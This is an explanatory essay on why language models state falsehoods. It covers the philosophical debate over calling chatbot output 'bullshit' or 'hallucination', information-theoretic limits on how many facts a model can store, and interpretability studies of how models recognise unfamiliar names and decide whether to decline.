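Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, made the best-known argument that truth isn't among a chatbot's functions. They argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's developers built it to produce convincing text, not to represent the world, and that all its output is therefore bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter instead hides the fact that the truth of his statements is "of no central interest to him".

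Hicks and colleagues point out that some of Frankfurt's examples don't seem to involve concealment. Fania Pascal once told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a run-over dog, and she surely wasn't trying to deceive him about her knowledge of how such a dog feels. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing.

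In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they come from its design, which aims to produce likely continuations of text. They conclude that it is indifferent to the truth in either case. They accept that its output is true more often than chance would predict, but much of what a skilled human bullshitter says is also true.

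The part of this argument about a program without intentions would apply equally to a talking thermometer, which announces "It is 21 degrees" without intending to convey a truth. Nobody would call that announcement bullshit. Hicks and colleagues foresee a similar objection about rocks, and answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion, but the thermometer's announcement looks like assertion too. The relevant difference is that the thermometer's makers built it to be accurate, so even the soft version depends on what ChatGPT's makers built it to do.

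Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit. They compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection and say its function is to imitate human speech, and so to seem like a speaker with beliefs and an agenda. If such a function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what it is. Even if it doesn't, people may use ChatGPT to mislead others, as when a student hands in a generated essay. In his Language Log post, Mark Liberman calls the output of such systems "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". One of his readers thinks people mostly deceive themselves about what the program is doing.

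Hicks and colleagues argue that nothing a language model writes is hallucination, even when it is false. In Scientific American, they contrast ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there but whose eyes usually connect him with the world. ChatGPT perceives nothing, so it can't misperceive. They also invoke the one-process claim, saying that nothing unusual happens when ChatGPT writes something false. Models' lack of senses led tante to the opposite conclusion, that everything they write is hallucination.

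They also worry that the word "hallucination" suggests the wrong fix. If a chatbot misperceived its sources, better sources should help. But they report that attempts to connect chatbots to search engines and databases had failed. Their evidence dates from 2023. In the later test by Fan and colleagues, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's share of failed claims, so better inputs can help a great deal.

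### Replies to Hicks and colleagues

Many of the replies question whether a program can be indifferent to the truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, cites a summary of Frankfurt in which the bullshitter doesn't care whether her statement is true or whether the audience believes it, wants the audience to think she isn't bullshitting, and isn't lying. A politician who visits a town and says its people make it wonderful can meet all these conditions, but a program without intentions can't, because it can't want its audience to think anything. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* calls the idea of an indifferent program a category mistake, since something that can't care about the truth can't be indifferent to it either.

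However, "indifferent" also has a sense that doesn't involve attitudes. A sieve is indifferent to color because a grain's color doesn't affect whether it falls through. In this sense, a model is indifferent to the clerk's birthday but not to the capital of France, so the claim that models are indifferent to truth holds for only some outputs.

*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) uses theories of function, including those of Wright and of Houkes and Vermaas, to argue against Hicks and colleagues. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), a shorter piece for Times Higher Education, Routledge argues that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting. Routledge also compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but helps people find geographic north.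 Likewise, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

One of Routledge's readers objected that magnetic north isn't geographic north, and that a compass becomes more misleading as it nears the geographic pole. But this makes the comparison better, because probable text also matches true text for Shakespeare but differs from it for a clerk whom the training text mentions twice.

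Other writers are less interested in whether the label is accurate than in whether it is useful. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on a program. Sariyar (2026), in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, says language models are useful because they can produce continuations that people expect and can build on, without reference to truth. Hicks and colleagues describe ChatGPT in a similar way, but as a criticism. If producing such continuations were a model's only function, a false but usable one would fulfil it.

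### Mácha and the missing propositions

Jakub Mácha, a philosopher at Masaryk University, also thinks training aims at plausible text. But in *Language Without Propositions*, he argues that comparing a model to a bullshitter overstates what the model understands. A bullshitter understands the standard of truth he ignores, so he could tell the truth if he chose to. Mácha thinks a model can't disregard truth because it has no concept of it.

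Mácha argues that the underlying problem is that models don't represent propositions. He defines a proposition as a discrete unit that is true or false, can change without disturbing other units, and is linked to some state of affairs or to a good substitute, such as a curated database. He treats the lack of a reliable source as a separate problem, since even a model trained only on true sentences could recombine their words into false ones. He attributes invented facts mainly to the lack of propositions, which better data wouldn't fix.

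His clearest evidence comes from attempts to edit models. Researchers edited a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia" so that it answered "Windhoek" instead. The edit also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia, whereas correcting one row of a database wouldn't affect the others.

This shows that the model doesn't store its facts separately, but it could still represent them in some tangled form. Mácha himself writes that current models do represent simple propositions, with each one spread over a vast number of vectors, the lists of numbers that the network works with. What they lack is a separate, editable place for each fact. (Whether a model's internal activity distinguishes true statements from false ones is a matter for experiments with probes.)

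A thing also doesn't need propositions to malfunction. A smoke alarm malfunctions if it fails to sound during a fire. Mácha calls hallucination a flaw in the design of language models, which implies that the models ought to produce truths. Hicks and colleagues think that developers never designed them to do so.

### Whether training can give a model the function of being right

Mácha quotes two replies to the claim that training has nothing to do with truth. The philosopher David Chalmers points out that developers usually fine-tune models with rewards for true answers. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that such training selects internal states because they help the model meet standards like factual accuracy.

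Wright's and Millikan's theories support the view that training can give a model the function of answering correctly, at least in the simplest case. If developers reward a model for correct sums, it has the parameters it does partly because they produced correct answers, which is what Wright requires of a function. Hicks and colleagues can't easily reject this reasoning, because they appeal to the same kind of selection when they argue that ChatGPT has the function of imitating people.

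Mácha replies that such training can also introduce new errors, as the edit about Namibia did. That is a good reason to doubt that the training always succeeds. But on Millikan's theory, a function depends on what selection favored, so something can have a function it often fails to perform.

A stronger objection is that training may not have favored truth. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy that sorts balls through holes of decreasing size. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects for size, not color. When human raters choose between two answers, training selects for what they prefer, and it may produce true answers only because raters often prefer them. In Jurafsky and Martin's ketchup example, the preferred answer was false. Training on sums selects for correctness much more directly, so the same assistant's function may be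 to give true answers in arithmetic but something closer to pleasing people when it answers questions about ketchup.

Chalmers also suggests that a model may need generally true beliefs about the world to predict text as well as possible. Mácha answers that probable statements are not always true, and cites a study in which the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appeared more often in large bodies of text than the correct statement.

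Even when a model's predictions follow the facts, following them needn't be their function. Tree rings record a tree's age, but a tree that grows no ring in a dry year hasn't malfunctioned. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about frogs, which snap at small dark moving things, including pellets thrown by an experimenter. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual system is for catching food, because catching food kept its ancestors alive, so snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Pellets didn't feed those ancestors, but pretraining rewards a model for predicting a popular myth just as it does for predicting a fact.

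Parts of a base model could still have the function of getting facts right. If the parameters that associate countries with capitals improved the model's predictions because the associations were correct, then that correctness explains why the model has those parameters. By contrast, the model has the parameters behind the myth about the brain because people repeat the myth.

Function by use doesn't depend on training. Engineers developed the magnetron, a tube that generates microwaves, for radar during the Second World War. In a microwave oven its function is to heat food, and its original purpose doesn't excuse a failure to do so. Likewise, if a company sells an assistant as a way to get answers, answering questions correctly becomes one of the assistant's functions, even if its base model only predicts text. This fits Karpathy's view that the hallucination problem belongs to the assistant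 and not to the model. The plan for use must still be reasonable, and people have better grounds for relying on an assistant without search for capital cities than for obscure birthdays.

### One false birthday and four functions

Suppose a user asks an assistant with no search tool for Orla Venstrand's birthday, and it states as fact that it is September 10, when it is actually June 2. Whether the assistant malfunctioned depends on what its function was.

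If the program's function is to predict text, it did not malfunction when it gave a date for her birthday. The training data contained nothing about it, so the best possible prediction was roughly a distribution spread over the calendar, and the program drew a date from that distribution as intended. A model with this function can still malfunction, for example by giving one date a probability of 0.99 without any evidence. A true statement can also be a bad prediction. If a novel's narrator has repeatedly said that the government of France has moved its capital to Lyon, a model that continues the novel by writing that the capital is Paris has probably predicted the next sentence badly.

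If the assistant's function is to earn reward, whether the false date is a malfunction depends on the scoring rule used in training. If the rule didn't penalize errors, training selected the assistant to guess, so the false date is an unsuccessful guess by an assistant that is working properly, and "I don't know" would have been a malfunction. If the rule deducted 1 point for an error, training favored abstaining when an answer was this uncertain, so the guess is a malfunction, and would be even if the date happened to be right.

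If a text generator's function is to serve the user, whether an invented answer is a malfunction depends on the user's purpose. An invented birthday for her subject fails a biographer who needs the real date or an admission that the assistant doesn't have it, but it serves a novelist who wants a plausible birthday for a fictional clerk of the same name.

The last candidate for the assistant's function is to do what its seller promised. If the seller promised accurate answers to factual questions, the assistant malfunctioned, as the Pentium did when it divided wrongly. It did not malfunction if the seller promised only fluent drafts that the customer must check.

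| Function | Is "September 10" a malfunction? |
|---|---|
| Predict text | no |
| Earn reward, if errors cost nothing | no |
| Earn reward, if an error costs 1 point | yes |
| Serve the user | yes for the biographer, no for the novelist |
| Fulfil the seller's claim | yes if the seller promised accuracy, no if it promised only drafts |

An assistant can have several of these functions at once, and they can conflict. If developers reward guesses in training and then sell the product as accurate, it malfunctions for its customers by doing what its training rewarded. Floridi and colleagues' distinction fits such a product fairly well. The product answers many questions correctly but sometimes also produces false statements that nobody wanted, which resembles misfunction more than a breakdown.

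The repair also depends on the function. Developers can change the scoring rule, and a user can give the assistant a document containing the date. If a product falls short of its advertising, the company can improve the product or change the advertising. If it only changes the advertising, the false birthday no longer counts as a malfunction by the seller's standard, but the biographer still has the wrong date.

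## What a model can store and what it loses

Orla Venstrand's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, so no model could have learned it from that text. But a model can also get a fact wrong when the text did contain it, because its parameters take up far less space than the text. On one influential view, a language model is a lossy compression of its training text, a smaller copy that lacks some of the detail, and the model rebuilds every answer from that copy.

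The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) introduces this view in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* with a story about a photocopier. In 2013 a Xerox machine at a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the machine stored a single image for parts of the page that looked similar, and it had used one room's label for all three. The workers would have noticed a blurry label, but the wrong numbers were easy to read.

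Chiang then asks his readers to imagine saving all the text on the Web to a server with 1% of the necessary space. A program could do this only by storing statistical regularities instead of the words, and it would answer questions with the gist of what it had stored. He thinks ChatGPT resembles such a program and calls its hallucinations "compression artifacts". He argues that a program that has discarded 99% of a text will have to fabricate much of what it reconstructs. *Do You Remember?* (2026) goes further. It calls hallucination "an inherent property of lossy decompression" and concludes that attempts to train it away treat only the symptoms.

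### The exact link between prediction and compression

Suppose two people have identical copies of a language model, and one of them wants to send the other a text. At each token, both copies compute the same probability distribution, so the sender needs to transmit only enough information to pick out the right token. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token of probability *p* costs almost exactly

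−log₂ p bits

and the cost of a text is the sum over its tokens. After "The capital of France is", the word "Paris" had a probability of 0.96, so it costs about 0.06 bits. If the clerk's real birthday is June 2, the month and day together cost about 8.6 bits. A program that knew only that a year has 365 days would need log₂ 365, or about 8.5, so the model saves nothing on her birthday.

This number of bits is the loss that pretraining tries to reduce. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) points out that minimizing the training loss is equivalent to minimizing the expected code length. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) explain that a compressor can also be used to make predictions, based on its code lengths. They found that large language models are competitive with standard compression programs.

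However, this kind of compression is lossless. The receiver recovers every word because the transmitted bits correct the model's wrong guesses. The receiver also needs the model, so a strict count of the compressed size should include its parameters, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes.

A chatbot's user has the model but not the transmitted bits. Feeding random bits to the decoder produces a random sample from the model's distribution, as a chatbot does at temperature 1. The missing bits hardly matter for "Paris", but for the clerk's birthday they contained the whole date. The mathematics of compression therefore supports Chiang's analogy, but the loss varies greatly from one sentence to the next.

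### How many facts fit

To measure how much a model can store, researchers need text that contains a known amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They generated the biographies with a program that chose among 50 sentence templates for each attribute, then trained models of many sizes from scratch on them. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored, and divided that by its number of parameters.

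Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it came up 100 times. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The models could also answer questions about the people, so they hadn't merely memorized sentences. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

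A century has about 36,525 days, so a birth date within it takes log₂ 36,525, or about 15 bits, to store. A model with a billion parameters that stores 2 bits in each can hold 2 billion bits, enough for at most about 130 million dates if it stores nothing else, not even English grammar. It must also link each date to a name. If there are a trillion possible names, recording which ones belong to real people adds about 15 bits per person, and the maximum falls to about 65 million. A model could instead store only the birth year, which takes under 7 bits rather than 15, and guess the month and day.

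In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed even the sentence templates. They trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried exactly 11 bits and no pattern could help predict it. They measured memorization by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data using the trained model from the number of bits the data contained. For the clerk's birthday, the same subtraction gives roughly zero. As the researchers added data, memorization rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits stored none of the data.

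Other experiments have produced different numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the design of Morris and colleagues and found about 0.8 bits per parameter in its own family of models. It presents its results as what the models managed to store, not as limits. Morris and colleagues likewise call their own figure a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible parameters.

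| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Birth dates per billion parameters, without names |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 130 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 66 million |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 240 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 53 million |

Even the highest of these figures is tiny compared with the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about two thousandths of a bit per training token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

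Real training text also contains junk, which leaves less capacity for useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special token before the useful text, like the domain name on a web page, reduced the loss in the 100-appearance case from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

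### When a fact gets too few bits

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest number of bits needed to keep errors below a chosen rate. Several groups applied it to hallucination in 2026.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider *N* questions, each with *K* equally likely answers. Nothing about one answer helps to predict another. Training includes *M* of the answers, and the model has *B* bits to store them. They prove that

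error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

where δ(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate on a stored fact that gets *r* bits. The part with δ covers facts that were in the training data but got too little memory. The rest covers facts that training never included, which the model can only guess.

If each question has ten possible answers, storing one answer exactly takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold 48 answers. If the model must store 50 answers in that space, its error rate on them can be as low as 1.1%. With 500 answers, the error rate is at least 65%, and with 2,000 it is at least 79%, not far below the 90% from random guessing.

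Spreading 160 bits of memory over all 500 facts produces more correct answers than storing some of the facts exactly. In the ideal case, a model that spreads its memory answers about 170 questions correctly. If it stored 48 facts exactly and guessed the rest, it would answer only about 93 correctly. So when every fact is equally likely to be asked about, the most efficient memory is unreliable about all of them. When some facts come up far more often, as in real text, giving them more bits produces more correct answers.

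Wang and colleagues tested the idea by teaching open models random pairs, each linking an invented name to one of ten labels. They trained only a small adapter, a set of additional parameters attached to the model. As the number of pairs grew, the error rate on pairs from the training data climbed towards 90%, though more slowly with a larger adapter. The models began to fail on reworded questions with fewer pairs than on the original wording, so a model can store a fact well enough to answer one wording of a question but not another. The error rate on names that weren't in the training data stayed near 90%. The experiments don't show that models store facts as efficiently as the theory allows, and Wang and colleagues don't treat the adapter's size as a direct measure of *B*.

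### Why an efficient memory makes confident errors

Limited memory explains why a model makes errors, but not why it makes them confidently. A model that has lost a fact could in principle answer "I don't know". Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that, under certain assumptions, answering this way isn't the most efficient use of limited memory.

They consider a model that gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. There are *n* facts, scattered at random among a vastly larger number of plausible claims, and every other claim counts as false. The theorem states that the model needs at least about

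n × KL(scores on facts ‖ scores on false claims) bits

and that an ideal memory can get by with that amount. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution *P* differs from another, *Q*:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

If facts and false claims got the same scores, the divergence would be zero and the model would need no memory, but its scores would be useless for telling facts from false claims.

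Guo and Li then work out which scores give the lowest log-loss, a penalty like the one in pretraining, for a fixed amount of memory. The best solution gives every fact the same high score and rejects most false claims outright, but gives the remaining fraction *q* of false claims the same score as the facts. This takes log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact, so a model with *b* bits per fact accepts one false claim in every 2ᵇ.

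Suppose that 10,000 of the 10 trillion possible 13-digit codes are valid, and that the model has 10 bits for each valid code. It will accept one invalid code in 1,024, or nearly 10 billion of them. With 20 bits per code, it will still accept about 9.5 million.

A fingerprint check works in a similar way. A guard who remembers only a short fingerprint of each valid code will let in everyone with a valid code and anyone whose invalid code has a matching fingerprint, because the guard can't tell those codes apart. Guo and Li describe a data structure that uses this method and comes close to their bound.

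The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose can't remove only these errors, because the model is as confident in some false claims as in the facts. Any confidence threshold that rejects those claims also rejects every fact. A model can avoid some false claims by also rejecting some true ones, but with a given amount of memory it can't reduce both kinds of error at once. This limit holds even though every claim outside the list is assumed to be false, so the model would always be right to reject a claim it hadn't seen.

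The assumptions also limit what the theorem shows about chatbots. Real facts are often related, so a model can infer some from others. The proof that eliminating false positives takes unlimited memory applies as the number of possible claims grows without limit, but about 31 bits per code would be enough to store the 10,000 codes above without error. The ideal model in the theorem also effectively trains on claims labeled true or false, which a base model doesn't do.

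Guo and Li argue that the memory left for random facts is small in practice, because language and other regularities reduce the training loss more and so take up capacity first. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in training, and it wrote fluent but false profiles instead of leaving gaps.

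They also tested their prediction by training small networks to distinguish 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, treated as true, from all other such strings. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. In the network with one parameter per true string, the scores required about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. When training put more weight on recognizing true strings, the networks accepted many more false ones. When it put little weight on them, the scores for both kinds spread out, which fits the predicted pattern less well. A language model came within 14–22% of the minimum when fine-tuned on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and when fine-tuned on invented codes.

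*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn rules as well as facts. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule about family relations yields the fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that has the rule needn't store that fact separately, but the rule itself takes up memory that could otherwise store facts. In the paper's experiments, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 made models of the same size accept more false claims about facts that no rule could supply. The effect was smaller in larger models.

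### Kept facts and lost ones

The Xerox copy labelled all three rooms 14.13 square metres, but only the first room had that area. The machine printed the three labels from the same stored image, yet Chiang calls only the two incorrect ones artifacts. The correct label differs from the other two in counterfactual dependence, as the thermometer differs from the stopped clock. If the first room had measured 15.13, the copy would have shown 15.13, but if the second room's area had been slightly different, the copy would not have changed, as long as the machine still treated the labels as alike.

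Compression therefore makes accuracy a matter of degree. Facts that appear often in the training text can survive almost perfectly, while rare ones lose details or disappear. Even *Do You Remember?* describes hallucination as proportional to compression loss, with less of it expected for frequent items. By that rule, a fact that the model kept without loss involves no hallucination, which contradicts the claim that all output is hallucination.

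A language model regenerates even its best-stored facts token by token and never looks them up, but that doesn't make them hallucinations. A computer also regenerates a document from a zip file, which contains no readable copy of the text, and nobody calls the restored document a hallucination. The zip format does guarantee an exact match, which a language model doesn't, and the model's fluent prose doesn't show which details it has kept and which it has filled in. That is a good reason to check its answers, but it doesn't mean that the well-stored facts are wrong or right only by luck.

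Chiang proposed that his analogy would stop applying once models produced text good enough to train new models. That has since happened, at least for some purposes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, learned its reasoning style from another model's output, but it still lost facts as they added more pairs. So models can meet Chiang's condition and still have lossy memories.

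### Where generalization goes beyond the copy

Chiang himself describes the main way a compressed text can yield more than the original contained. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. The program reproduces every sum in the file and also solves sums that weren't in it. He argued that GPT-3 hadn't worked out the rules, because it correctly answered nearly all sums with two-digit numbers but only 10% of those with five-digit numbers. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, before developers commonly rewarded models for correct sums, so its failures are weak evidence about later models.

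Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to rely more on patterns that many passages share. With a large enough training set, the models completed passages from it word for word no more often than passages they had never seen, so those completions came from general patterns rather than stored copies. Delétang and colleagues found that language models could compress images and audio without being trained on either, whereas a JPEG of one photograph doesn't help compress another.

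So "a compressed copy of the Web" is too narrow a description of a language model, and an answer that appears nowhere in the training text isn't necessarily a fabrication. But generalization works only where there is a rule to find. A model can use the rules of arithmetic to work out a sum it hasn't seen, but it can't work out a harbour clerk's birthday from her name. Xu and colleagues describe hallucination about random facts as "unwanted generalization", in which the model extends its confidence from facts it has seen to claims that only resemble them.

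## Whether recalled and invented answers differ inside the model

An invented answer such as "September 10" reads just like a recalled one such as "Paris", but the model may compute them differently, even though both go through the same layers and the same random draw. The network uses dozens of layers to compute the probabilities for each token. Each layer updates a vector for every token, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens through attention. Researchers test for a difference by recording these vectors while a model answers, and by changing them to see what happens to the answer.

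### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 base models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They labeled a name known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between.

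They then analyzed the vector at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a vector as the sum of a few components from a large catalogue. Many of these components, called features, respond to a topic that people can recognize. Some of Gemma's features responded almost only to known names, and others almost only to unknown ones. The best known-name feature responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the best unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*, a film that doesn't exist. Both features responded this way for all four kinds of name.

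A feature could respond to unfamiliar names without affecting the answer, as a warning light can come on without affecting the engine. To find out, Ferrando and colleagues changed the vector itself:

new vector = old vector + α × d

Here *d* is the direction of the feature and α is the strength of the push. The researchers applied this push to the assistant versions of the models and asked them 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter assistant decline almost every question, and also a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers altered the network so that no part of it could write in the unknown-name direction, the assistant declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the assistant to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

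The effects were weaker in larger models. The added vector was also about twice as long as the one it changed, so the experiments show that the feature can control refusals, but they are weaker evidence of how much it controls them at its natural strength.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. In Gemma, early layers gather information about a name at its last token. Later layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and some of these carry the relevant fact from the name to where the answer begins. These heads drew more on known names than on unknown ones, and strengthening the feature made them draw less on a name the model knew. So when the model invents a birthday for the harbour clerk, it is probably taking much less information from her name than it would from a known one, rather than recalling a date normally and getting it wrong.

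Ferrando and colleagues found these features in base models, which have not been trained to decline questions, and the same features affected refusals in the assistants. They take this as evidence that post-training reuses a distinction that pretraining already produced. Base models are the clearest case for the all-hallucination thesis, but even one that will give a birthday for anyone shows different activity for names it has facts about.

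### A default that familiarity switches off

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced similar behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and published the results in their online series Transformer Circuits Thread. When they used it as a base model and gave it the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. By following which features raised or lowered the activity of others, they arrived at roughly this sequence:

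1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, as Michael Jordan's is, features specific to that person activate "known answer" features, which suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features.
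4. With the refusal suppressed, features for sports in general and for Jordan in particular make "Basketball" the likely answer. Nothing suppresses the refusal for Batkin, so the assistant apologizes.

On this account, an assistant declines to answer unless something familiar overrides that default. The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The assistant then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features while asking about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of naming his sport.

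Other results fit less well. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the assistant decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions needed to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say they published cases where their method worked, and that in many others it didn't.

This mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, so it can fail when the name is familiar but the model hasn't stored the fact requested. When the researchers asked the assistant to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing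 them strongly enough made the assistant decline. The likely explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then made a plausible guess from what it had stored about his field.

If that is right, an assistant is fairly unlikely to invent an answer about Orla Venstrand, since two mentions in meeting minutes would hardly make her name familiar. It would be more likely to invent a birth date for a clerk who appeared in hundreds of minutes that never gave one. Something similar may explain why DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday instead of abstaining.

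### False answers that come from recall

The model's guess about Karpathy still differed internally from its recall of a well-known fact, because the "known answer" features were only weakly active. For some false answers, this difference is much smaller. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

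Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago", where he began his political career. A model that has learned this association may use it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call such an error an associated hallucination. If a model has learned almost nothing about the person and prints a city anyway, they call the error unassociated. (Their example of a true answer from the same association is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught law there and took his degrees in New York and Massachusetts, so people can make the same kind of mistake.)

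Researchers put 12,293 factual questions to each of two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and always took the most probable token. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name in each question to the rest of the sentence, and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They counted an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

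Inside LLaMA, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. The vectors for the subjects' names were about as long in both cases, but up to 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. At the position where the answer begins, the vectors for correct answers and associated errors varied widely between questions, because each received information about its own subject. The vectors for unassociated errors varied less, because they received little information about their subjects and mostly reflected the wording the questions shared.

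Cheang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could separate wrong answers from correct ones. They report AUROC, here the chance that a detector gives a better score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The results for LLaMA were as follows.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
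|---|---|---|
| Vector at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The model was typically as confident in associated errors, such as that Obama was born in Chicago, as in its correct answers, so the probability of an answer was useless for telling the two apart. The best probe did better than chance, so the two kinds of answer differ somewhat inside the model, but its score of 0.69 is too low to rely on.

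The sorting method accounts for part of this result. It counts an error as associated only if the error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so it selects errors that resemble recall. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements, but note that separate interventions on the vectors at the name and at the last token gave the same pattern. The study also covers only short factual completions by two fairly small models. A larger model might store the birthplace more firmly and override the association.

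Associated errors matter more than their number suggests, because they concern subjects people ask about. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. In the most popular group, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. In the least popular group, about one in a hundred errors was associated. Models make fewer mistakes about popular subjects, but a detector misses a larger share of those mistakes.

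Training a model to decline questions has the same problem. After LLaMA had learned to decline 1,000 questions that led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had been answering correctly. After similar training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to such errors. A model can learn fairly easily to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar names, because those cases have much more in common than cases in which a familiar name leads to the wrong fact.

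### Probes for truth

Researchers use truth probes to look for a more general signal. They feed a model many true and false statements, record the vector at the last token of each and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on subjects it wasn't trained on, the model's activity may contain a general marker of truth. That would count against Mácha's claim that nothing in these models represents true and false propositions in a way that could constrain what they write.

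Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results of this kind in 2023. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated their method on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained each probe on all subjects but one and tested it on the one left out. On the final layer, accuracy ranged from 72% for animals and companies to 97% for capitals, though the capitals set overlaps with the cities set.

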